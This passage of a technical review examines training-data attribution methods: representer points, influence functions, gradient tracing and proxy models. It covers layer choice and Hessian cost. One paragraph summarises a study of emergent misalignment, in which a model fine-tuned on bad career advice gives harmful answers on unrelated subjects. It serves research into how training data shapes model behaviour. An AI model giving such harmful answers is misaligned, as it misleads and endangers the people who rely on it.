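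The complaint is more justified for large datasets with many classes, where the user must either store many gigabytes of features and scores or recompute them at every step. It also applies when λ is very small, or when the user wants to refit the lower layers too. "Complex" is also a fair description when the training code only handles random batches, because full gradients and a line search then require a second training procedure. Gradient tracing uses only gradients the existing code already computes.

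Whether the refit is worth even a small effort depends on the use. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested representer points on several tasks in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. The method found mislabelled examples much better than random on logistic regression and better than random on neural networks. It predicted the results of retraining better than random scores did on logistic regression, but not on neural networks.

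### Methods that need no refit

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) keeps the sum over training examples but drops the L2 penalty. The method moves the last-layer weights a small distance from their trained values, then writes the trained weights as the result of a Newton step back. Each example's gradient contributes a separate part of that step. The method needs no λ, but it again requires the inverse Hessian, at least for the last layer. It also assumes that the original network was close to a stationary point, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can break this assumption.

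*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) describes a way to obtain such a sum without a stationary point. When the features are fixed, each step of gradient descent on the last layer adds multiples of the current batch's feature vectors to that layer's weights. Summing these multiples over training gives each example's total weight, and the final score is exactly the starting score plus the sum of the weighted similarities. This removes the need for the penalty and the line search, but it requires recording the multiples during training.

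Damping leaves the model unchanged, so the influence formula needs no refit. Trying another damping value only means recalculating the scores, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a way to choose the value without retraining. Representer points need a new refit for every λ, but they allow a simple convergence check. If the terms do not add up to the refitted model's score, the refit has not reached a stationary point.

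## Explaining a refitted model instead of the original

If the terms of a representer decomposition add up to the refitted model's score, they explain that model exactly. But a user who asks why a network mistook an antelope for a deer is asking about the original network. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection without testing it. Yeh and colleagues had already tried to answer it by making the refitted model copy the original network's outputs, but this works only if two models with the same outputs also have the same explanation.

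### What faithfulness requires

An explanation is faithful if it describes the original model and not a substitute. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition. Two networks can both classify 90 percent of the test images correctly but make their mistakes on different images, so the substitute may not make the mistake that needs explaining.

Equal outputs are harder to achieve, but two models with equal outputs can still differ in which training examples mattered. The model with one parameter learns θ = 3 from the targets 1, 2 and 6, and also from the targets 3, 3 and 3, so the two fitted models agree on every input. Retraining the first without the 6 moves θ to 1.5, while retraining the second without any one of its targets leaves θ at 3.

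Scores can also predict the results of retraining without describing the model they are meant to explain. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* scored the training texts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 twice, using gradients from the model before and after fine-tuning. The scores from before fine-tuning predicted the results of retraining slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.182 against 0.161, though gradients from that stage can hardly describe what the fine-tuned model learned from the texts. The paper also points out that such tests compare the scores with many networks of the same design, each trained on a different subset of the data. They do not check whether the scores fit one particular trained network.

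### Copying the original model's outputs

The refit by Yeh and colleagues starts from the original last-layer weights and replaces each training label with the original network's own output. Let pᵢ be the original network's probabilities for training example i, and sᵢ the refitted model's. The refit minimises

(1/n)·Σᵢ [−Σₖ pᵢₖ log sᵢₖ] + λ‖Θ₁‖²

where k runs over the classes. The term in brackets is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when sᵢ equals pᵢ. The original weights already achieve this, so any difference between the two models comes from the penalty.

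Yeh and colleagues do not bound that difference, but we can. The original weights match the outputs perfectly, so their score on this objective is just the penalty, λ times the sum of their squares. The refitted weights score at least as well, so the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of sᵢ from pᵢ over the training images is at most that penalty. If the sum is 50 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 0.05, which is roughly the divergence between probabilities of 0.90 and 0.78. A small λ therefore keeps the two models close on average over the training images, but the bound does not cover any particular query.

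The evidence for the defence is the VGG-16 check described earlier, in which the summed terms almost perfectly matched the "actual" output. It is unclear which model produced that output. Yeh and colleagues call the original parameters Θ_given, but they write the actual output with Θ, their symbol for the refitted parameters. Taken literally, this means the test compares the refitted model's output with its own decomposition. The theorem guarantees that these match at a stationary point, so the test would show only that the refit had converged. If they meant Θ_given, the test also shows that the refitted model closely reproduces the original's outputs. Under either reading, the test doesn't show that the two models depend on the same training examples.

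### What the weights measure once the labels are gone

The representer weight of an example is αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn), where gᵢ is the gradient of its loss with respect to its class scores. To find gᵢ for the output-copying refit, write uₖ for the refitted score of class k, so that sₖ = exp(uₖ)/Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). The probabilities pₖ add up to 1, so the cross-entropy is

−Σₖ pₖuₖ + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to uₖ is sₖ − pₖ, which gives

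αᵢ = (pᵢ − sᵢ)/(2λn)

Each example's weight is proportional to the gap between its original and refitted probabilities. The formula doesn't include the example's true label, so the label can affect the weight only through its effect on the original network during training.

Suppose the original network gives a photograph a 0.97 probability of being a zebra and the refitted model gives it 0.95. The photograph's weight for the zebra class is then proportional to the difference, 0.02, whatever its label. If the model were refitted to the labels instead and still gave 0.95, the weight would be proportional to 0.05 if the label were "zebra" and to −0.95 if it were "antelope".

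Yeh and colleagues describe αᵢ as an example's resistance to shrinking the weights. The penalty pulls every score towards zero, and αᵢ is large for the examples whose probabilities change most as a result. These tend to be examples the original network was unsure about, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the scores change a little.

The examples in this calculation need not be training examples. If someone ran the same refit on photographs the original network had never seen, the terms would still add up exactly to the refitted score. Tsai and colleagues, whose generalized representers include this method as a special case, state that the model need not have been trained on the data used for the fit. The decomposition validly expresses the refitted model's score through a set of examples, but it is only indirectly connected to how the original network learned.

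The three-target example shows how much the labels matter. With the squared loss, a refit to the labels and a refit to the original output of 3 both end at θ = 3/(1 + 2λ), but they give very different terms:

| Refit to | λ | Refitted θ | Term for target 1 | Term for target 2 | Term for target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Original outputs | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
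| Labels | 0.005 | 2.97 | −65.68 | −32.34 | 100.99 |
| Original outputs | 0.005 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here, copying the outputs keeps the terms from growing without bound as λ shrinks. But it gives all three targets equal credit, even though retraining without the 6 would halve the prediction and retraining without the 1 would raise it to 4.

The table also shows that two refits can produce the same model but different explanations of it. Tsai and colleagues prove more generally that many sets of weights give the same function whenever the matrix of similarities between training examples is singular. With 50,000 images and 512 features, that matrix has rank 512 at most, so there are at least 49,488 independent ways to change the weights for a class without changing its score on any query. If the training features span all 512 dimensions, some sets of weights reproduce the original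 last layer exactly, without a refit. In the three-target example, any three numbers that add up to 3 decompose the original model's score, so an exact sum is not evidence that the individual terms are right.

Yeh and colleagues used the output-copying refit for the animal photographs, which affects how to read the antelope result. The four training photographs had large negative terms for the antelope class, which means the refitted model gave them a higher antelope probability than the original network did. This fits the explanation that the original had learned to keep the antelope score low on such pictures, but that explanation relies on labels, which the refit did not use. The original network classified one of the four photographs as a deer, so the refit trained mainly towards "deer" on that photograph, whatever its label was.

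None of this applies if the original training already included the penalty and reached a stationary point. In their test on mislabelled images, Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression with the penalty from the start, so they explained the original model.

### Sensitivity to λ

Sui and colleagues examined how the explanation changes with λ for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For one test image, they listed the three training images with the largest terms at λ = 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The three images at 10⁻⁵ appeared in none of the other lists, and no image appeared in more than two of the four. The original network was the same each time, so a ranking that described it would not depend on λ.

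This result comes from one test image, and Sui and colleagues do not report how precisely each refit converged. According to the formula for the output-copying refit, the ranking should settle as λ approaches zero, because the gap pᵢ − sᵢ shrinks in proportion to λ and the two cancel. The ranking may therefore have changed completely between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ because the refit at 10⁻⁵ stopped too far from its stationary point, or because 10⁻⁵ is still not small enough. The ranking settles only once λ is well below the curvature of the loss, which is tiny when a network is very confident. In either case, users have no simple rule for choosing a λ whose ranking they can trust.

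Sui and colleagues also found that, at a fixed λ, four test images with the same predicted class received the same three training images in the same order. They explain that the part of each term that does not depend on the query mostly determines the ranking. Queries from one class usually have similar features, so the terms change little between them.

A ranking of this kind can still be faithful, because the model may treat the four images alike, but it does little to explain why the model got one particular image wrong. The method also tends to return the same examples for every query with the same prediction, whether or not those examples caused it. The recurrence of the same four photographs for all 12 antelopes is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than it appears.

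### An expansion around the original weights

The local Jacobian expansion, which Sui and colleagues propose as an alternative to the penalised refit, works as follows:

1. Take the original last-layer weights, Θ_given, and assume that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero there.
2. Take one step uphill to nearby weights Θ*, where the loss is slightly higher.
3. At Θ*, compute the gradient ∇lᵢ of each training example's loss and the Hessian H of the last layer.
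4. Write the original weights as the result of a Newton step back from Θ*:

Θ_given ≈ Θ* − (1/n)·Σ H⁻¹∇lᵢ(Θ*)

5. Multiply both sides by the query's features f_q. The term for each training example is an equal share of Θ*f_q plus that example's own part of the step back.

In the three-target example, suppose the uphill step goes from θ = 3 to θ = 3.1. The three gradients there are 2.1, 1.1 and −2.9, and H = 1. Each target's term is an equal share of θ, 3.1/3, minus a third of the target's gradient, which gives 0.33, 0.67 and 2. These terms add up to 3, and each equals the target's contribution to the mean. A longer uphill step would give the same terms.

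Only the step back distinguishes between training examples, but most of the score comes from the equal shares. Sui and colleagues note that the step back closely resembles the influence formula restricted to the last layer. In their image experiment, the two methods selected similar examples.

In a classifier with a row of weights for each class, adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Hessian in step 4 has no inverse without damping. The expansion also takes its gradients at the perturbed weights Θ*. This did little harm in one check, where the top three images for a test image stayed the same as the uphill step grew twentyfold.

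Faithfulness depends most on the assumption in step 1 that the original last layer is close to a stationary point. Suppose training stopped at θ = 2 and the uphill step leads to 1.9. The gradients are then 0.9, −0.1 and −4.1, and the Newton step leads to θ = 3, not back to 2. The terms are again 0.33, 0.67 and 2, which add up to the score of a fully trained model that the user does not have. Early stopping therefore brings back the problem Sui and colleagues set out to solve.

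The main experiment compares how quickly each method finds deliberately flipped labels. On pictures of horses and cars, the expansion found about 3 percent more of them than the penalised refit, or around 60 more images, after a simulated user had checked 40 percent of the training data. On film reviews, the gain was about 1 percent, or 35 reviews. These gains are small, and finding wrong labels does not test faithfulness. The main argument for the expansion is its derivation, which starts from the original weights.

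### Taking the weights from the original model

Tsai and colleagues compare the penalised refit with methods that take their weights from the original network. They begin with conditions that an explanation by training examples should meet, such as changing smoothly with the query. They prove that any explanation meeting a set of these conditions is the product of a weight for the training example and a similarity between that example and the query. Representer points and influence functions both have this form, so researchers can change one factor while keeping the other fixed.

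One experiment compared three ways of obtaining the weights, with the similarity always computed from products of gradients from the trained network. The surrogate weights come from a penalised model fitted to the original network's outputs, as in the defence by Yeh and colleagues. The direct weights measure how sensitive the original network's loss on each example is to the network's output, using the true label. The tracked weights add up these sensitivities over training.

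To test the weights, Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10 percent of the training examples, starting with those that supposedly lowered a query's score most. They then retrained the network and measured how far the score rose. A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Yeh and colleagues had suggested a similar test. The average rises were:

| Source of the weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | 1.88 | 2.27 |
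| Original model | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Tracked during training | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 |

The surrogate weights did much better than random removal but worse than the weights from the original model. On MNIST, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the surrogate and original weights just overlap, and Tsai and colleagues describe their performance as similar. The networks were small, with about 95,000 parameters and two classes. The experiment measures the effects of retraining, so it does not test faithfulness directly, but it gives no reason to fit a surrogate when the original network's loss is available. With the original network, however, the terms no longer add up exactly to its score.

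### Linearised models and small proxies

Other attribution methods also replace the original model. TRAK, a widely used method from 2023, replaces the network with a model that is linear in the parameters around their trained values, as Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, explain. It then calculates influences for that linear model. At the trained parameters, the linear model has the same outputs as the network and the same gradients, so it responds in the same way to a very small change in any parameter. It can still be wrong about what happens when removing an example moves the parameters further. (The PBRF, by contrast, keeps the network and replaces the training objective.)

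A small proxy model resembles the original much less than a refitted model does. Researchers use proxies when attribution for a large model takes too much computation, or when its developer has not released the parameters. They train the proxy on the same data and apply its attribution scores to the large model.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with image classifiers of different sizes. They computed TRAK scores on each model and used each set of scores to predict how the largest model would behave after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.21 with the largest model's scores and 0.19 with the smaller models' scores, including those from some models 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply only for models more than 1,000 times smaller.

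These results support using proxies in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the models share the same attributions, because two sets of scores can each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcomes and be unrelated to each other. Khaddaj and colleagues found a large overlap between the top training images for models of different sizes, but they show this through examples and do not measure it.

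They also compared language models directly, without any attribution method. They trained models of several sizes on ten collections of text and checked whether the collections that gave a large model a low loss did the same for a small one. The losses of a model with 57 million parameters were highly correlated with those of one with 760 million, although the smaller model was trained with 175 times less computation. For a model trained with 370 times less computation, the correlation was poor on two of the six test sets, both made up of questions and answers. The effect of a whole collection of text therefore seems to transfer well between sizes, but this does not show that the effect of a single example does.

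*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* varied the design of the proxy as well as its size, and it also tested whether copying outputs helps. The target was a ResNet-9 that told cats from dogs. Some proxies trained on the labels alone, while others also trained to match the target's outputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each proxy's TRAK scores and the results of retraining the target:

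| Proxy | Size relative to target | Labels only | Labels and target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

Training on the target's outputs brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but barely changed the quality of their scores. According to the paper, this is probably because two models can have nearly the same boundary between classes but very different gradients. A design similar to the target's mattered much more than size, since TinyResNet did twice as well as ResNet-18 with less than a hundredth of its parameters.

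This is the best evidence against relying on matched outputs, but it does not apply directly to representer points. The refit by Yeh and colleagues keeps the original model's features and changes only the last layer, so the refitted model is a much closer substitute than any of these proxies, which have to learn their own features. Its main weakness is that the labels drop out of the weights. This did not happen with the proxies because TRAK still uses the labels.

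Two papers from 2026 tested transfer by changing the training data of language models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful advice about one subject also gives harmful answers about others. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave such answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores before fine-tuning lowered this to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, but scores from other models, including models from other families, also helped. Paulo and colleagues conclude that broadly the same examples are harmful across models, but that the examples that matter most differ from model to model.

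*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence scores from a one-billion-parameter model to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models. Rewriting based on this borrowed ranking was sometimes more effective and sometimes less effective than rewriting based on each model's own, depending on the model and the stage of training. Because a borrowed ranking can work better, a successful intervention does not show that the ranking describes the model it is applied to. Developers who only want to choose better training data can still use another model as a proxy, which may save a lot of computation. They cannot rely on the proxy to explain a particular mistake, because it may have learned from different examples.

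Some developers avoid the issue by making weaker claims about their methods. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that finds the training passages most similar to a model's output, using a learned map from the model's internal features to a searchable index. The paper calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

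## Lower layers: why a stationary point is harder to reach, and what is lost by freezing them

Pruthi and colleagues object that a stationary point is harder to compute when the lower layers are included. They do not say how much harder, or how much an explanation loses when those layers are frozen.

### A curve of minima

The two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², used earlier to illustrate singular Hessians, also shows why training all the layers together is harder. Its lower layer is a and its last layer is b.

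If we freeze a at 1, the loss becomes ½(b − 1)². This is convex, with the same curvature everywhere and a single stationary point, b = 1. Freezing a at 2 instead moves the stationary point to b = ½, but there is still only one.

When a can change as well, every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. These minima form a curve with two branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0, but the loss at the origin, halfway between them, is ½. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so the joint problem is not convex. The origin is also a stationary point, the saddle described earlier.

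The minimum that a training run reaches now depends on where it starts. The best step length also depends on the current parameters. At each minimum (a, b), the Hessian has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1), where gradient descent needs steps about fifty times shorter.

Each step also takes longer when the lower layers are trained, because stored features can no longer be reused. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One epoch took about 90 seconds for the whole network and half a second for a new last layer on stored features. The last layer also needed only 40 epochs instead of 160, so its training was about 720 times faster overall.

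### When a singular Hessian does no harm

The Hessian at (1, 1) is singular, and Kreer and colleagues argue that singular Hessians make influence functions fail for modern networks. But the formula can still give the right answer if we replace the inverse with the pseudo-inverse H⁺, as Schioppa and colleagues propose. H⁺ inverts H only in the directions that are not flat.

Suppose we give weight ε to a new example with input 1 and target 2. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), which lies along the direction with eigenvalue 2. The formula gives

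dθ/dε = −H⁺∇l_z = (½, ½)

Both parameters rise at a rate of ½, so the output ab rises at a rate of 1. We can check this against the output that minimises the reweighted loss, which is

ab = (1 + 2ε)/(1 + ε)

This also rises at a rate of 1 at ε = 0. The formula does not determine where on the new curve of minima a fresh training run would end, but the output is the same everywhere on that curve.

*TLXML* (2025), a paper on explaining models that learn from many tasks, defines influence functions with the pseudo-inverse for this reason, and suggests that this would also work in ordinary supervised learning. *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (2022) proves that the pseudo-inverse is exact under certain conditions. The proof assumes that, after a small change to the objective, gradient descent restarts from the old minimum and takes very small steps. If the change preserves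 the shape of the set of minima, and the objective meets some smoothness conditions, the pseudo-inverse gives the exact rate at which the end point moves.

The paper illustrates why the condition on shape is essential with a surface like a Mexican hat, whose minima form a circle. A small deformation can turn some of these minima into saddles. Gradient descent then moves away from them, so its end point jumps. Damping would make the Hessian invertible here, but it would not predict the jump.

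### A penalty on the last layer alone

The penalty in the representer point method also changes the set of minima. The 2018 theorem of Yeh and colleagues assumes a stationary point in all the network's parameters but penalises only the last layer. They do not discuss whether a useful point of this kind exists, but we can work this out. For the two-parameter network, the objective is

½(ab − 1)² + λb²

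Setting its derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

(ab − 1)b = 0

(ab − 1)a + 2λb = 0

The first equation requires either ab = 1 or b = 0. If ab = 1, the second becomes 2λb = 0, so b = 0, which contradicts ab = 1. If b = 0, the second becomes −a = 0. The only stationary point is therefore the origin. It is a saddle, and the network outputs 0 there for every input.

The minima have disappeared because raising a and lowering b always reduces the penalty. The table shows the best value of b for several values of a, with λ = 0.01:

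| Lower weight a | Best last-layer weight b | Output ab | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.09998 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 |

The objective approaches zero but never reaches it, so joint training never finishes. But if we freeze a at its value in any row, b is an exact stationary point of the last-layer problem. The pseudo-inverse does not reveal the problem with joint training. At (1, 1), it predicts that adding the penalty lowers both parameters by 0.005, because it ignores the slope that the penalty creates along the old curve of minima.

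The same argument works for ReLU networks without normalisation. Take one unit in the last hidden layer, and let v be its weights into the class scores. Multiplying the weights and bias into the unit by c and dividing v by c leaves the class scores unchanged, but the unit's part of the penalty becomes

λ‖v‖²/c²

At c = 1, this falls at a rate of 2λ‖v‖² as c grows. The rate must be zero at a stationary point, so v must be zero. This applies to every unit in the layer, so Θ₁ = 0 at every joint stationary point, and the network gives every input the same scores. The representer theorem still holds there, but the scores it decomposes are all zero. Normalising the features to a fixed size would prevent the rescaling, unless the network then multiplies them by a learned scale.

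The usual refit avoids this problem by freezing the lower layers. If they are unfrozen, reaching a stationary point of the joint problem requires changing the objective first.

### Penalising every layer

A penalty on both parameters brings the minima back. The objective is now

½(ab − 1)² + λ(a² + b²)

When λ is below ½, the loss has a saddle at the origin and two minima, one at a = b = √(1 − 2λ) and the other at a = b = −√(1 − 2λ). With λ = 0.01, the output at either minimum is 0.98. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1.96 and 0.04, so it is invertible.

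Research on the training of ReLU networks extends this result. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows that rescaling a unit lowers the total penalty until its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. If w is the vector of incoming weights and v is a single outgoing weight, this follows from the inequality

½(‖w‖² + v²) ≥ ‖w‖·|v|

which *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) uses for the same purpose. The right-hand side does not change when the unit is rescaled, so the penalty cannot fall below it. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar argument for any number of layers. Ordinary weight decay on every layer therefore removes the obstacle.

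Reaching a minimum can still take a long time. In the two-parameter network, the smaller eigenvalue is 4λ, which comes entirely from the penalty. When λ = 0.001, the steepest direction is about 500 times as curved as the flattest, so gradient descent moves slowly along the curve whose points were all minima without the penalty. If we freeze a at 1, only one direction remains, and its curvature is slightly above 1.

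Representer points would not account for the lower layers even at a perfect joint stationary point, because the theorem treats the features as given. A training photograph may have shaped the features of every other photograph, but its term in the sum covers only its effect on the last-layer weights. The influence formula can also cover its effect on the lower-layer weights.

### One hidden layer at a time

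Yeh and colleagues suggest a way to apply their theorem to lower layers without solving the joint problem. They treat the part of the network from the input up to a chosen hidden layer as a network whose outputs are the values of that layer's units. They then freeze everything below the layer and refit that layer's weights with a penalty, using a loss that makes the refitted units match the original ones. For ReLU units this loss is convex in the layer's weights, so each refit remains easy to solve.

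The result expresses each hidden unit's value, before the ReLU, as a sum over the training examples. That could help explain why a particular unit responds to small antelopes. These sums do not decompose the network's final score, because the layers above combine the units nonlinearly. For a layer with 512 units, each query would have 512 sums, with no rule for combining them into one influence per training example. The refit is also fitted to the original units' values instead of the labels, and it takes the features from the layer below as given. The paper's main experiments apply the theorem only to class scores.

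### Retraining the last layer alone

Freezing the lower layers changes the computed influence even if one retrains the last layer instead of estimating the effect of retraining it. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70 percent of CIFAR-100. They counted a training image as memorised if including it in the training set raised the network's probability of classifying it correctly by more than 25 percentage points. They then repeated the experiment with 4,000 last layers, each trained on a random 70 percent of the images, using features from one network trained on all the images.

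| | Whole networks | Last layers on frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Memorised training images | 18,099 | 38 |

Each last layer was trained on fewer images than the network that supplied the features, but was almost as accurate as that network, which reached 75.9 percent. The excluded images still helped through the features. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation is present before the final layer.

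They also looked for pairs in which one training image strongly affected the classification of one test image. They found 457 such pairs with the last-layer models, but in most of them the two images did not look alike, and the estimates differed widely from those for whole networks. A perfect last-layer influence function would reproduce these results, including the failure to find the memorised images. If training on the four antelope photographs made the lower layers unresponsive to small antelopes, refitting only the last layer without those photographs would not undo that.

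Memorisation is only one kind of influence, and this experiment covers one design of network, but *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) is consistent with its result. The paper found that no single layer, including the last, stood out as receiving more influence from memorised examples than from typical ones, although researchers had commonly believed that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

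### The cancellation effect

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, give another reason to avoid the last layer. They argue that examples share most of their features by the time they reach it, so they push on the same weights in conflicting directions. For example, if one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4.9, the weight moves by only 0.1, but both examples can receive large influence scores. They call this the cancellation effect, and they measure it for a set of weights with the ratio

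total size of all the examples' pushes / total distance the weights moved

In the two-example case, the ratio is 9.9/0.1 = 99. A high ratio means that examples get large scores from weights that training hardly changed, so it is hard to tell which examples mattered.

The biases are a clear case. The network adds these constants whatever the input, so nearly every example pushes on them. In a small convolutional network that sorted news articles into four topics, the 102 biases received slightly more total push than the weights but moved only about a sixth as far. Influence scores that left out the biases were better at identifying the articles that mattered.

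Yeh and colleagues then compared the layers of this network. They computed gradient tracing scores from one layer at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different examples. To test the scores, they removed the training articles that supposedly helped a query most, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its prediction for the correct topic. The average of this change over different numbers of removed articles is called AUC-DEL+, and it should be negative. AUC-DEL− is the same measure for removing the articles that supposedly harmed the query, and it should be positive.

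| Layer used for the scores | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | AUC-DEL+ | AUC-DEL− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | not given | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The early layers clearly did better. With last-layer scores, removing the supposedly harmful articles made the prediction worse. But the third layer did worse than the last at finding helpful articles, so performance did not decline steadily from the lower layers to the upper ones. Using all the layers worked about as well as using the first alone, so these figures are stronger evidence for including the lower layers than for dropping the upper ones.

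### Why word embeddings can be informative

The first layer of a language model stores a vector of numbers, an embedding, for each word. Although this layer is simple, its gradients can help reveal why two sentences are related. The gradient for an embedding passes back through all the layers above, so it depends on how the network used the word in that sentence. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two examples that used it as a negation and had the same label. The similarity was −0.05 between a plain negation and a sentence containing "not only".

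An example's gradient is zero for every word it does not contain, so the score is a sum over the words that the training example and the query share. This sum is fast to compute and shows which words contribute most. Sentences with no ordinary words in common still share the markers that the model adds at the start and end of each input.

Yeh and colleagues tested these scores on BERT and a newer language model, RoBERTa, after fine-tuning both to classify text. They compared the scores with three methods restricted to the last layer. For each query they removed between 10 and 100 supposedly helpful examples and retrained ten times for each number removed. The average changes in the prediction for the correct class were:

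| Task and model | Influence functions, last layer | Representer points | Gradient tracing, last layer | Gradient tracing, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.021 | −0.166 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.011 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.030 |

All three last-layer methods had little effect, which suggests that restricting them to the last layer was a bigger problem than the choice of method. The gap is large for BERT, but for RoBERTa it is only about as large as the standard deviations of the individual figures (0.014 to 0.027), so the RoBERTa result is weak evidence.

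The most practical test used 40 comments that BERT had narrowly misclassified. Retraining without removing any training comments corrected a mistake 30 percent of the time. Removing the 50 comments with the most harmful scores before retraining raised this to 73 percent when the scores came from word embeddings, but only to 33 percent when they came from last-layer influence functions. The last-layer scores were therefore almost useless for finding the comments behind a particular mistake.

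Part of the problem may be that last-layer scores depend too little on the query. One training comment ranked among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments, which resembles what Sui and colleagues found for representer points. When Yeh and colleagues replaced the similarity of last-layer features with a simple measure of shared words, the result for toxic comments improved from −0.013 to −0.067, so some of the advantage of word embeddings probably comes from matching words. In the sentence-pair task, matching words did not help, but word-embedding gradients still did well.

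### Limits of the evidence for early layers

Yeh and colleagues state that their analysis covers networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. It may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text. They also did not test every type of data and model, because each test requires so much retraining. The experiments on toxic comments and news used tens of thousands of fine-tuning runs.

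The early-layer scores also came from gradient tracing, not from influence functions with a Hessian. An inverse Hessian reduces the effect of directions in which many examples have large gradients, so it might weaken the cancellation effect. It did not fix the last-layer scores, but these experiments do not show its effect in the lower layers. Even for the second layer of the small convolutional network, with 6,400 weights, influence functions took 3.52 seconds of preparation per training example, or about 49 hours for 50,000 examples. Gradient tracing took 0.004 seconds per example.

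Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenge both the preference for the first layer and the cancellation ratio. They fine-tuned four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on eight language tasks with deliberately corrupted data. They scored the training examples with one group of layers at a time, removed the 30 percent with the worst scores and retrained. A layer's cancellation ratio correlated weakly or not at all with the accuracy after retraining (between −0.4 and 0.3). They also prove that adding a weight with a very high cancellation ratio can make a corrupted example easier to separate from a clean one.

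Early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually gave the best results in the larger models. The classification head, the last layer, was usually the worst when scores were averaged in the standard way. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15 percent higher than the worst. This pattern also appeared with DataInf, a method that approximates the inverse Hessian, so it is not specific to gradient tracing. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, though, no choice of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

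Yeh and colleagues removed examples to change the prediction for one query, whereas Vitel and Chhabra removed examples that seemed harmful to a whole validation set. A layer could be good for one purpose and poor for the other. Vitel and Chhabra also measured the cancellation ratio at a single checkpoint instead of over the course of training, so their test of it is less direct.

They also found that the last layer's poor results depend partly on how one combines the scores. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate. When each validation example instead voted for the training examples that seemed most harmful to it, last-layer gradient tracing on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12th place to joint first among the combinations of layer and method. Averaging had therefore hidden useful information about corrupted data in the last layer. Voting still does not recover the influence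 that Feldman and Zhang found in the features, because it uses the same scores, which treat those features as fixed.

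## Computing influence through every layer of a large network

The influence formula can in principle include influence through the lower layers, which last-layer scores leave out, but the Hessian for all the weights in a large network is enormous.

### From gigabytes to exabytes

A Hessian over p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes around p³ operations, according to Zhu and Cangelosi. The table compares the network that Pruthi and colleagues trained on MNIST with a one-billion-parameter model, assuming four bytes per number.

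| | MNIST network | Billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 240,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Storage for the parameters | 1 megabyte | 4 gigabytes |
| Entries in the Hessian | 57.6 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| Storage for the Hessian | 230 gigabytes | 4 million terabytes |
| Operations to invert it | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ |

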